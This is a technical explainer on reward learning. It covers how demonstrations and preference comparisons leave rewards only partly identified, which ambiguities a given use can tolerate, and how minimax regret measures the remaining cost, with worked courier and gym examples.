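# Learning only the part of a reward that affects decisions

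## What a learned reward is for, and why data leave it ambiguous

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what a system should aim for, using what people do or how they judge what a system does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could state how much weight each factor should get.

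Many reward functions almost always fit the same feedback, often no matter how much of it there is. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. The ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates recommend the same behaviour, but it can be a serious problem otherwise, because the learner may settle on the wrong one.

### Rewards, policies and regret

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which describes an environment where an agent makes a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function and the transition dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Because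 outcomes depend on chance, researchers judge a policy by its expected return, and call it optimal if no other policy does better. Regret is the return an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the best one under the true reward.

For example, suppose a courier at a depot can take one of two routes. The sure route always gets the parcel there in reasonable time, an outcome worth 4. The risky route leads to a good outcome worth x with probability p, and otherwise to a bad outcome worth 0. The exact value of x is unknown, but it lies between 5 and 12. The routes are the actions, p belongs to the transition dynamics, and the three values make up the reward function. There is only one step, so discounting has no effect.

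The risky route has an expected return of p times x, so it is the better choice exactly when x exceeds 4/p. Suppose p is 0.5. If x is 12, the risky route is worth 6, and a courier who takes the sure route has a regret of 2. If x is 5, the risky route is worth only 2.5, and taking it means a regret of 1.5. We can fix the other two values at 4 and 0 without losing generality, because doubling all three values or adding 10 to each would not change any choice of route. Those two numbers only set the scale, so x is the only real unknown.

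### Demonstrations and comparisons

Most evidence about rewards comes in one of two forms. In the older form, the learner observes a person performing the task. Inferring a reward from such demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning because it works back from a policy to a reward. Ng and Russell (2000) first formalized the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that the demonstrator behaves optimally.

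Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to perform. Few people could steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip, yet most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. One neural network fitted a reward to the answers while another learned a policy that maximised that reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough for most of the robotics tasks and Atari games they tried.

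People make mistakes in such answers, so the learner needs a model of how choices depend on the reward. The usual model makes the better option more likely to win, without making it certain. For two courses of behaviour A and B with returns G(A) and G(B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·G(A)) / [exp(β·G(A)) + exp(β·G(B))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Researchers usually call it Boltzmann rationality when the person has more than two options. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the better option more often. With β = 1, they choose an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference in return. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two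 players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Demonstrations fit the same formula, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) shown to them. A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have performed, so the denominator becomes a sum over all of them. Switching a robot off also fits, as a choice not to let it continue. But a demonstration doesn't come with a list of alternatives, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that assumes the wrong ones may draw the wrong conclusion about the reward.

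Bradley–Terry is still the default model of preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard basis for the reward models used to train language models, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses it as the standard model of preferences between trajectories.

The model describes people only roughly. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust it because human raters make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. They assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of acting optimally, and that human motivation does not reduce to preferences. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse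 and Abate (2024) found that the standard models of demonstrators tolerate some errors, but that even a mild mistake about the demonstrator's discount factor or the transition dynamics can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

### Why many rewards fit

Even with an exactly correct choice model and unlimited feedback, a learner may be unable to determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies this condition, called partial identifiability, in which several different rewards fit even infinite data of a given kind. For example, if two rewards lead an expert to behave identically, demonstrations cannot distinguish them. The same is true of comparisons when two rewards produce the same preferences between trajectories. More of the same data would fix an ordinary shortage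 of data, but it would not resolve this ambiguity.

Researchers have known of the problem from the start. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell then described exactly which rewards fit, for environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), let a₁ stand for the action that the expert takes. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

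(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state if the agent follows the expert's policy. Multiplying this product by P_a₁ gives the average value of the states that the expert's action leads to, and multiplying it by P_a instead gives the average for the alternative action. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

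Any positive multiple of a solution is therefore also a solution. So is a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same return and is optimal. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell favoured small rewards that make the expert's action better than the next best by as wide a margin as possible. These criteria give a definite answer but don't guarantee that it is the expert's real reward.

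A later line of work keeps all the candidates instead of choosing one. The feasible set is the set of all rewards that fit the feedback received so far, an idea that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, trace to work that Metelli and colleagues published in 2021. Each piece of feedback acts as a constraint, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the common ones:

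- A demonstration by an optimal expert admits every reward under which the expert's policy attains the highest possible expected return.
- If the expert may fall short by some amount t, the demonstration admits every reward under which the expert's regret is at most t.
- An error-free preference for B over A admits every reward that gives B at least as high a return as A.

Only the rewards that satisfy every constraint remain, so new feedback can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the approach to several suboptimal demonstrators. However, Lazzati and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no learner can estimate the feasible set efficiently in environments with very many states.

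For the courier, the feasible set is initially the interval from 5 to 12. If an expert who always picks the better route takes the risky one when p is 0.5, then x must be at least 8, and the set shrinks to the interval from 8 to 12. Seeing the same choice on a hundred similar days would not narrow it further. An error-free comparison between a risky trip that ended well and a sure trip would not narrow even the original interval, because every x in it is greater than 4.

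A less reliable judge could reveal more. If the judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a risky trip that ended well beats a sure one in 88% of comparisons when x is 6 and in 95% when x is 7, so the win rate determines x. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones, because the error rate depends on the size of a difference, while a noiseless answer shows only its direction. They point out that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Relying on it in practice would be unwise. An x of 10 and an x of 11 give win rates of 99.75% and 99.91%, and a judge who gave one careless answer in a hundred would obscure the difference.

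### The whole reward, or enough of it to act well

Researchers have had two different reasons for wanting a learned reward. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, valued the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability matters most here. An apprentice who copies the expert courier learns to take the risky route. That becomes a mistake if roadworks cut p to 0.3, because even an x of 12 then gives the risky route an expected return of only 3.6. An apprentice who knows x can work out the right choice for any p.

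Abbeel and Ng aimed for good performance and showed that a learner can achieve it without knowing the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, with unknown weights. The expected return of a policy then depends only on those weights and on the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected return is within ε of the expert's for every set of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. These sets include the true weights, so the learner does not need to identify them.

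Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give a margin above ε. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies then performs about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and the sufficient number of demonstrations both grow only slightly faster than the number of features. The weights that the algorithm tries need not resemble the expert's.

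This is a strong result, but its guarantee covers only a narrow use. Feature expectations depend on the transition dynamics, so a match in one environment guarantees nothing in another. A learner that matches the expert also may not surpass them. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse gives the example of a chess program that only imitates strong human players. It may become slightly better than they are, but to invent new strategies and outclass them, it would need something like a reward to maximise. People also sometimes want to know the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treat preference elicitation, the attempt to find out what someone wants, as a separate purpose from learning a policy.

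A learner may not need to recover the whole reward, only enough of it to act well on the tasks it will face. Skalse and colleagues argue that identifying the reward uniquely "is often unnecessary", because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same result in a given use. Lazzati and Metelli make the use part of the problem, which they define as some feedback, an application and a measure of loss. When the application is planning, the loss is regret in the environment where the policy will run. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the tacit assumption behind much of this practice, that the learned reward has the same optimal policy as the true one. That assumption can easily fail for the courier at p = 0.5. A learner that settles on an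 x of 7 takes the sure route, and gives up 2 if x is really 12.

At p = 0.9 the same learner would not need to know x. The threshold 4/p is then 4.44, which is below every possible value of x, so the risky route is always best. At p = 0.5 the threshold is 8, and the learner needs to know whether x is above or below 8. Distinguishing 6 from 7, or 10 from 11, would not change the choice of route. The value of x matters only when p is between 1/3 and 0.8. Below that range the risky route is not worth taking even if x is 12, and above it the risky route is best even if x is 5. A courier who will face only one value of p therefore needs at most one yes-or-no answer about x, but a courier who may face any value in that range needs an answer for each threshold, and together those answers determine x.

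## Working out which reward differences a given use can ignore

What the courier needs to know about x depends on p. Skalse and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a general test of whether unlimited data of a given kind would be enough for an intended use.

### Data and uses as ways of sorting rewards

The test treats the data and the use as functions of the reward R. The data, f(R), is what a learner would eventually see if R were the true reward, and the use, g(R), is whatever the learner wants to compute from R. For the courier, f(R) might be the route an expert takes when p is 0.4, and g(R) the best route when p is 0.5. If the true reward is R₁, a sensible learner with unlimited data could end up with any R₂ for which f(R₂) = f(R₁), because R₂ would have produced exactly the same data.

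Each function therefore sorts all possible rewards into groups, with two rewards in the same group if the function gives the same output for both. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the function's invariance partition. The learner can find out which group of f contains the true reward, but nothing finer, so the groups of f describe the ambiguity of the data. The groups of g describe the ambiguity tolerance of the use, because exchanging one reward for another in the same group doesn't alter the result. The use tolerates the data's ambiguity exactly when, for every pair of rewards,

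f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, every group of f has to fit inside a single group of g.

One pair of rewards is enough to show that a use fails the test. When p is 0.4, the risky route is worth taking only if x exceeds 10, so an expert takes the sure route whether x is 7 or 9. At p = 0.5, the sure route is best if x is 7 and the risky route is best if x is 9, so watching the expert at 0.4 is not enough to plan at 0.5. At p = 0.9, the risky route is always best, so the use has only one group and tolerates any data, including none.

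When the condition holds, Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g and say that f is no more ambiguous than g. The relation can also compare two kinds of data. If f ≤ g but not g ≤ f, then f carries strictly more information about the reward. The order is only partial, because two functions can each separate rewards that the other does not. For example, an expert's choices at 0.4 separate an x of 9 from an x of 11 but not from an x of 7, while choices at 0.5 do the reverse.

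If g can be computed from f alone, then f ≤ g in this order, because equal inputs to a calculation give equal outputs. Much of the framework's usefulness comes from this fact. If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for a use, so is everything computed from it alone. A better algorithm can't remove that ambiguity, so one proof about the intermediate quantity covers every learning method that relies only on that quantity.

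### Changes that keep a reward in its group

Skalse and colleagues describe each group of rewards by the changes that turn one member into another, because there are infinitely many rewards and nobody could list the groups. Their rewards have the form R(s, a, s′), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, so the same action can earn different amounts depending on which state follows.

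The oldest of these changes is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a longer delivery passes through a checkpoint with a potential of 3, every other potential is zero, and γ is 0.9. The courier gains 2.7 on arriving at the checkpoint and loses 3 on leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of arrival, the loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it cancels the gain. Over a complete trajectory, all the potentials cancel except the one at the start, which shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition dynamics. Adding 10 to all three of the courier's rewards is potential shaping with a potential of −10 at the depot.

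Successor redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)],

where the average runs over the next states S′ that the action can lead to. Take the courier with x = 10 and p = 0.5. Swapping the rewards of the good and bad outcomes, so that the good one is worth 0 and the bad one 10, leaves the risky route with an expected return of 5. It still beats the sure route's 4, and the choice doesn't change. Values of 7 and 3 would do just as well. A learner that takes the bad outcome to be worth 0 and the good one at least 5 has ruled out the swap by assumption, but someone who only watches route choices at p = 0.5 has no evidence against it. The swap is harmless only at this value of p, and a change in the transition dynamics can expose it: at p = 0.9 the original reward makes the risky route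 worth 9 and the swapped one makes it worth 1.

Some researchers avoid redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action. The courier's reward would then give one number for each route, with no outcomes to swap. Skalse and colleagues point out that this assumes the person is indifferent to how an action turns out. It can also hide the problem, since Skalse and Abate note that averaging over outcomes gives an equivalent reward only for one set of transition dynamics. For example, a value of 5 for the risky route is correct only at p = 0.5.

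Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. Masking lets the reward take any value on certain transitions, usually unreachable ones, which no sequence of actions from the starting state can produce. For example, if the courier's van can't reach an island, the reward for deliveries there can be anything.

The loosest change is the optimality-preserving transformation. It allows any new reward R₂ for which some function Ψ of the state satisfies

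E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R₁. Here Ψ plays the part of a new value function: it gives the return available from each state under R₂. The condition lets those values be anything, provided that the same actions attain them. If the risky route is best at the depot, R₂ can make it worth 100 in expectation and the sure route worth 99, or −1,000. Potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling all satisfy the condition. Masking unreachable transitions may not, because it can alter the best action in states that the agent never visits, though this makes no difference to what the agent actually does.

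### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues then worked out which changes to the reward each kind of data cannot rule out. Several of their results concern the Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a fixed policy. A trajectory fragment is any finite stretch of behaviour, and a complete trajectory runs from a starting state to the end.

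| What the learner observes, without limit | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Enough to act optimally in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | Successor redistribution | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Successor redistribution, potential shaping | Yes |
| Trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational policy | The same, plus masking of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes |
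| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start, masking of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (Boltzmann noise) | Masking of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories (Boltzmann noise) | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, masking of unreachable transitions | Yes |
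| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and masking of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least positive scaling and everything that the noisy version leaves open; the full set is unknown | Not always |
| Preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, positive scaling, masking of unreachable transitions | Yes |

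A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator illustrates how the entries arise. In each state, it chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the action's value if optimal behaviour follows. The choice frequencies determine the differences between the Q-values within a state but not their overall level. Potential shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by that state's potential, which leaves the differences unchanged, and successor redistribution doesn't affect Q-values at all. Skalse and colleagues proved that any other change to the reward alters the choice frequencies. Even positive scaling does, because doubling the rewards makes the demonstrator choose more consistently. With β = 1 and x = 10, an expert courier at p = 0.5 takes the risky route 73% of the time. That frequency determines the route's expected value, which is 5, but not how the value divides between the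 two outcomes.

An optimal demonstrator reveals less, since the learner sees which actions are best but not by how much. The result also requires the demonstrator to take every optimal action at least sometimes, so that the learner can treat an action it never sees as worse. Otherwise, the all-zero reward would again fit any behaviour. Real experts may well pick one favourite among several equally good actions, but Skalse and colleagues argue that this causes only a mild error when the aim is to find a good policy. The learner wrongly rejects some good actions, but it doesn't regard a bad action as optimal.

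If the learner sees only where an optimal expert goes, and not what the expert would do elsewhere, its observations constrain the reward even less. The reward can vary widely in states the expert never visits, as long as it does not make going there attractive. This ambiguity is harmless if the learner will start in the same place and also act optimally.

The last column is encouraging, since almost every kind of data is enough for acting optimally. But every "yes" depends on strong conditions. The data must be unlimited, the learned reward must be used in the environment the data came from, and the learner's model of the person must be correct. Skalse and colleagues left open how much can be learned from a data set of a given size, which matters when each answer takes a person's time.

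### Comparisons when outcomes depend on chance

An error-free judge who compares finished trips reveals only that a good trip beats a sure one, which beats a bad one. This ranking fits both x = 10, where the risky route is better (5 against 4), and x = 5, where the sure route is better (2.5 against 4).

If each route had only one possible outcome, ranking the outcomes would rank the routes. When outcomes are uncertain, the courier has to weigh how much better a good trip is against how much worse a bad one is, and a ranking doesn't include those amounts.

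The result for noiseless comparisons depends on the environment because in some environments the judge's answers indirectly reveal amounts. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a single state with two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns as much as taking the second once, so an error-free judge would report a tie, which determines the ratio between the two rewards. The courier's judge could similarly compare whole days of two trips each. Ignoring discounting, a day with two sure trips is worth 8, and a day with one good and one bad trip is worth x. The judge prefers the mixed day exactly when x exceeds 8, which is what the courier needs to know at p = 0.5.

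It also helps to ask the judge whether they would rather have the sure trip or an even chance of a good or a bad one, which answers the courier's question directly. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice, preferences between all such gambles determine the value of outcomes up to scaling and a constant shift. Skalse and colleagues extended this result to rewards and found that preferences between gambles over trajectories are enough for acting optimally. So the failure occurs only with error-free comparisons of outcomes that have already happened. This matters in practice because a person judging two video clips sees only what happened.

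Noisy comparisons do give amounts, through their error rate. Under the Boltzmann model, if P is the probability that the judge prefers a certain one-step fragment to an empty fragment with a return of zero, then the reward of that step is

R = (1/β) · ln[P / (1 − P)].

The learner can therefore determine the reward of every possible transition, but not of impossible ones. The noiseless answer indicates only whether P is above or below 50%. It can be computed from the noisy answers, but not the reverse, so by the rule about computed quantities it leaves the reward at least as ambiguous.

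A wrong noise model, however, can cause much larger errors than confusing neighbouring values of x. With β = 1, an x of 8 means that a good trip beats a sure one in 98.2% of comparisons. A learner planning for p = 0.5 therefore picks the risky route if the win rate is above 98.2% and the sure route if it is below. If the judge answers at random one time in twenty and otherwise follows the model, the win rate can never exceed 97.5%. Even if x is 12, the learner infers an x of about 7.65, and more answers would only make it more certain of that wrong value. It therefore takes the sure route, with a regret of 2.

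Some gaps in the noise model do less damage. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which the learner has to infer the amount of noise along with the reward. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same positive number, then doesn't change the comparison probabilities. Neither change affects which route is best. If the courier's learner doesn't know β, it can still find x by dividing the log-odds of good over sure, β(x − 4), by those of sure over bad, 4β. For uses that need the absolute level, the paper adds questions about whether a single response exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, and proves that these remove the remaining ambiguity.

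That calculation needs the same β for both comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops this assumption because people may pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, and may also have default answers that don't depend on the reward. If the log-odds of good over sure are 4, for example, x could be 8 (with β = 1), 12 (with a less attentive judge, β = 0.5) or 5 (with a very attentive one, β = 4). The learner can still tell which option is better if there are no defaults. But the paper proves that if defaults are unrestricted, any reward can fit the comparison probabilities, so the learner can't tell even that. Resolving this ambiguity requires some restriction that separates attention and defaults from reward, and a larger model, a Bayesian prior or more data of the same kind would not resolve it.

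*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, a 2026 paper on learning from several experts, considers judges of unknown reliability, some of whom may consistently give the opposite of the right answer. Their comparisons determine the reward only up to shifting and scaling, and the scale factor can be negative. For example, a panel of honest judges who like good trips gives the same answers as a panel of contrary judges who like bad ones. The way the learning algorithm initialises the reward determines which interpretation it settles on. This ambiguity matters for any use that involves choosing well, so the learner needs outside information, such as that a particular judge is honest.

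*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same two steps to tasks with several objectives, working out which rewards produce the same comparisons and then what a learner can still guarantee. It also notes, citing work by Knox and colleagues, that the reward is easier to identify if people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best behaviour than if they judge it by the reward it collects. How much comparisons reveal about the reward therefore depends partly on the psychology of how people judge clips.

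### Ranking every policy as well as finding the best

The "yes" entries for acting optimally assume that the learner can find an optimal policy once it has a reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms often find only a good policy. A reward with the correct optimal policy could then mislead the learner, because it might rank the other policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and Abate therefore studied a more demanding use, in which the learned reward must rank all policies as the true reward does. They proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determine the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution, which don't change the ranking, so they are enough to recover it in full. Demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator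 generally aren't enough. They suffice for every possible reward only when the environment has a single state and two actions, because knowing the better action then determines the whole ranking.

The courier's choice between two routes is such an exception. But suppose there is also a ferry, worth 3 for certain. An optimal expert who takes the risky route shows that this route beats both alternatives, but not whether the sure route beats the ferry. A learner could value the ferry at 4.5 and still agree with everything the expert does at x = 10. This error would do no harm if the learner then took the risky route. If the learner missed that route in its search, it would choose the ferry over the sure route and do worse than it needed to.

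The use also determines how wrong the learner's model of the person can be. Skalse and Abate considered a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality when the demonstrator actually behaves in some other way. If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the demonstrator just has to take every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. If it needs the whole ranking of policies, the model can be wrong only about the value of β. If someone takes the risky route 60% of the time, the ferry 25% and the sure route 15%, the learner would identify the best route correctly but put the other two in the wrong order.

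A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator has no such leeway, even if it needs only the optimal policies. A learner can tolerate errors in its model of the demonstrator only if the model distinguishes rewards that the use does not need to distinguish. A learner using the Boltzmann model infers how much better one action is than another, and it can get those amounts wrong and still identify the best action. Under the optimality model, it infers only which actions are best, so any error affects something it needs.

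### Demonstrators who discount differently

Potential shaping is harmless because the gain on entering a state cancels the loss on leaving it, and the cancellation depends on the discount factor. The checkpoint with a potential of 3 adds 2.7 to the reward on arrival and subtracts 3 a step later. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the later loss counts for only 1.5, so visiting the checkpoint brings a net gain of 1.2. With a potential of 300, the net gain would be 120. Demonstrations from someone with γ = 0.9 are consistent with both potentials. Skalse and Abate proved that, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, a reward learned from someone with one discount factor may have the wrong optimal policies under another.

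People may not have a constant discount factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. A reward t steps ahead then has weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t, so its weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

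Hyperbolic discounting can make a person's preferences change over time. In the paper's example, with k = 1, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). After buying it, they can exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home (0). At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home. After they buy the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

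The paper therefore defines three kinds of agent, each optimal in a different sense. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership. The three coincide under exponential discounting, and the paper leaves open which of them describes people best. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, it proves that demonstrations determine the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping.

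Altering the gym example shows why this can be too little. Compare the original reward with another:

| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −30 |
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |

For a hyperbolic discounter at the start, the full plan is worth 1 under both rewards, buying and then going home is worth −1, and going home at once is worth 0. After the purchase, exercising is worth exactly 1 less than going home under both rewards. A naïve or sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would therefore behave identically under the two rewards, even with Boltzmann noise. But for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, the full plan is worth 8.9 under the original reward and −3.1 under the altered one. The best policy is to join the gym and exercise under the original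 reward, but to go straight home under the altered one.

Skalse and Abate proved that this happens for any true reward in nearly any environment where every task ends within a fixed number of steps. Unless the demonstrator's discounting over the first step equals γ, some other reward fits the demonstrations equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. With k = 1, the exception is γ = 0.5, where the two gym rewards agree. Even then, a person's hyperbolic discounting differs from exponential discounting over longer horizons, and they also proved that the difference shows up in some environment.

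Demonstrations fail to identify the optimal policy when the learner plans with a different discount function from the demonstrator's. They still give enough information to predict what the person will do, using the same form of discounting. The failure would also occur between two exponential discounters with different rates, but it matters for hyperbolic discounters because there is a good reason to change their discounting. Someone helping the gym-goer might want to know which plan is better by a standard that doesn't shift over time, and only exponential discounting provides one. Finding the better plan by that standard requires further evidence about the reward, beyond the demonstrations.

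### Combining different kinds of data

A different kind of data can provide further evidence about the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if two kinds of data are incomparable, meaning that each separates some rewards that the other does not, then the two together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone. This is because the combined data fail to reveal a change to the reward only when both kinds fail to reveal it, and each kind reveals some change that the other does not.

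Q-functions and exact returns each distinguish some rewards that the other does not. Potential shaping changes the Q-function, but some forms of it leave the returns of complete trajectories unchanged. Successor redistribution changes those returns but not the Q-function.

The courier example gives a simpler pair of data sources. An expert's choice of the risky route at p = 0.5 shows that its expected value is above 4, but not which outcome is the good one. Error-free comparisons of finished trips show that good beats sure and sure beats bad, but not whether the gamble is worth taking. It takes both kinds of data to show that the risky route is best for every p from 0.5 upwards, since the route is already better than the sure trip at 0.5 and raising p makes the good outcome more likely.

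The theorem guarantees less ambiguity, but what remains may still be too much for a given use, and the extra information may concern differences that the use could have ignored. Skalse and colleagues also found that most kinds of data have similar ambiguities within a single environment, which limits how much combining them can help there. They saw more promise in data from several environments. For the courier, that would mean watching the expert on days with different values of p. A choice at p = 0.4 would distinguish an x of 9 from an x of 11, and a choice at p = 0.6 would distinguish an x of 6 from an x of 7.

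## Measuring what the remaining ambiguity can cost

Lazzati and Metelli see two drawbacks in this yes-or-no test of whether a use tolerates the ambiguity of the data. The condition is hard to check, except for simple feedback and simple uses. The test also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be, so a use can fail it even if the wrong policy would be almost as good as the right one.

For example, suppose an expert courier takes the sure route when p is 0.48. Then x is at most 8.33. At p = 0.5, the better route depends on whether x is above or below 8, and both are still possible, so the test fails. But a courier who takes the sure route at p = 0.5 can lose at most 0.17, because the sure route is worth 4 and the risky route is worth at most 4.17.

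### The smallest loss a learner can guarantee

Lazzati and Metelli start from the feasible set F and describe each use of a reward by the set of objects the learner could deploy and a loss L(R, y), which measures how bad it is to deploy object y if R is the true reward. In planning, the objects are policies and the loss is regret. In imitation, the loss is the gap between the learner's return and the expert's. If the goal is only to know how much better one policy is than another, the object is a number and the loss is the error in that number.

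The true reward is somewhere in F, so the learner can limit its loss by choosing the object whose worst loss over F is smallest. That smallest worst-case loss is

I = min over y of [ max over R in F of L(R, y) ].

Lazzati and Metelli call I the uninformativeness of the feedback for the use. When the use is planning, I is the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. It is zero if a single policy is optimal under every reward in F.

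When p = 0.5 and x can be anywhere between 5 and 12, the courier's regret can reach 2 if it always takes the sure route and 1.5 if it always takes the risky one. It can lower this worst case by choosing at random. If it takes the risky route with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) when x is 12 and 1.5q when x is 5. Raising q lowers the first and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal, at q = 4/7. The expected regret is then at most 6/7, or about 0.86, for every x in the interval. This limit applies to the average over the random choice, since the courier still takes only one route on any given trip.

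Feedback that fails the yes-or-no test can still reduce the minimax regret. If an expert takes the sure route at p = 0.4, then x is at most 10, which lowers the minimax regret at p = 0.5 from 0.86 to 0.6. The expert's choice at p = 0.48 lowers it to 0.15.

The number is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the feasible set. Suppose an expert takes the risky route at p = 0.5. If the learner assumes a perfect expert, x is at least 8 and the minimax regret is zero. If it assumes that the expert may fall up to 0.5 short of the best return, x could be as low as 7 and the minimax regret is 0.4. Lazzati and Metelli note that a stricter assumption about the expert can lower the measured uninformativeness and never raises it, but can increase the error from having the wrong model, which the measure I does not include. If the expert was careless and x is actually 5, the learner that assumed perfection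 has a regret of 1.5.

### Why the best reward to use may not fit the feedback

Many systems choose a learned reward and pass it to a separate planner. The loss is the regret of a policy that is optimal under the chosen reward. If several policies are optimal, Lazzati and Metelli use the regret of the worst one. The robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the reward whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli proved that this reward can lie outside the feasible set, which is surprising because other methods look for a reward that fits the feedback.

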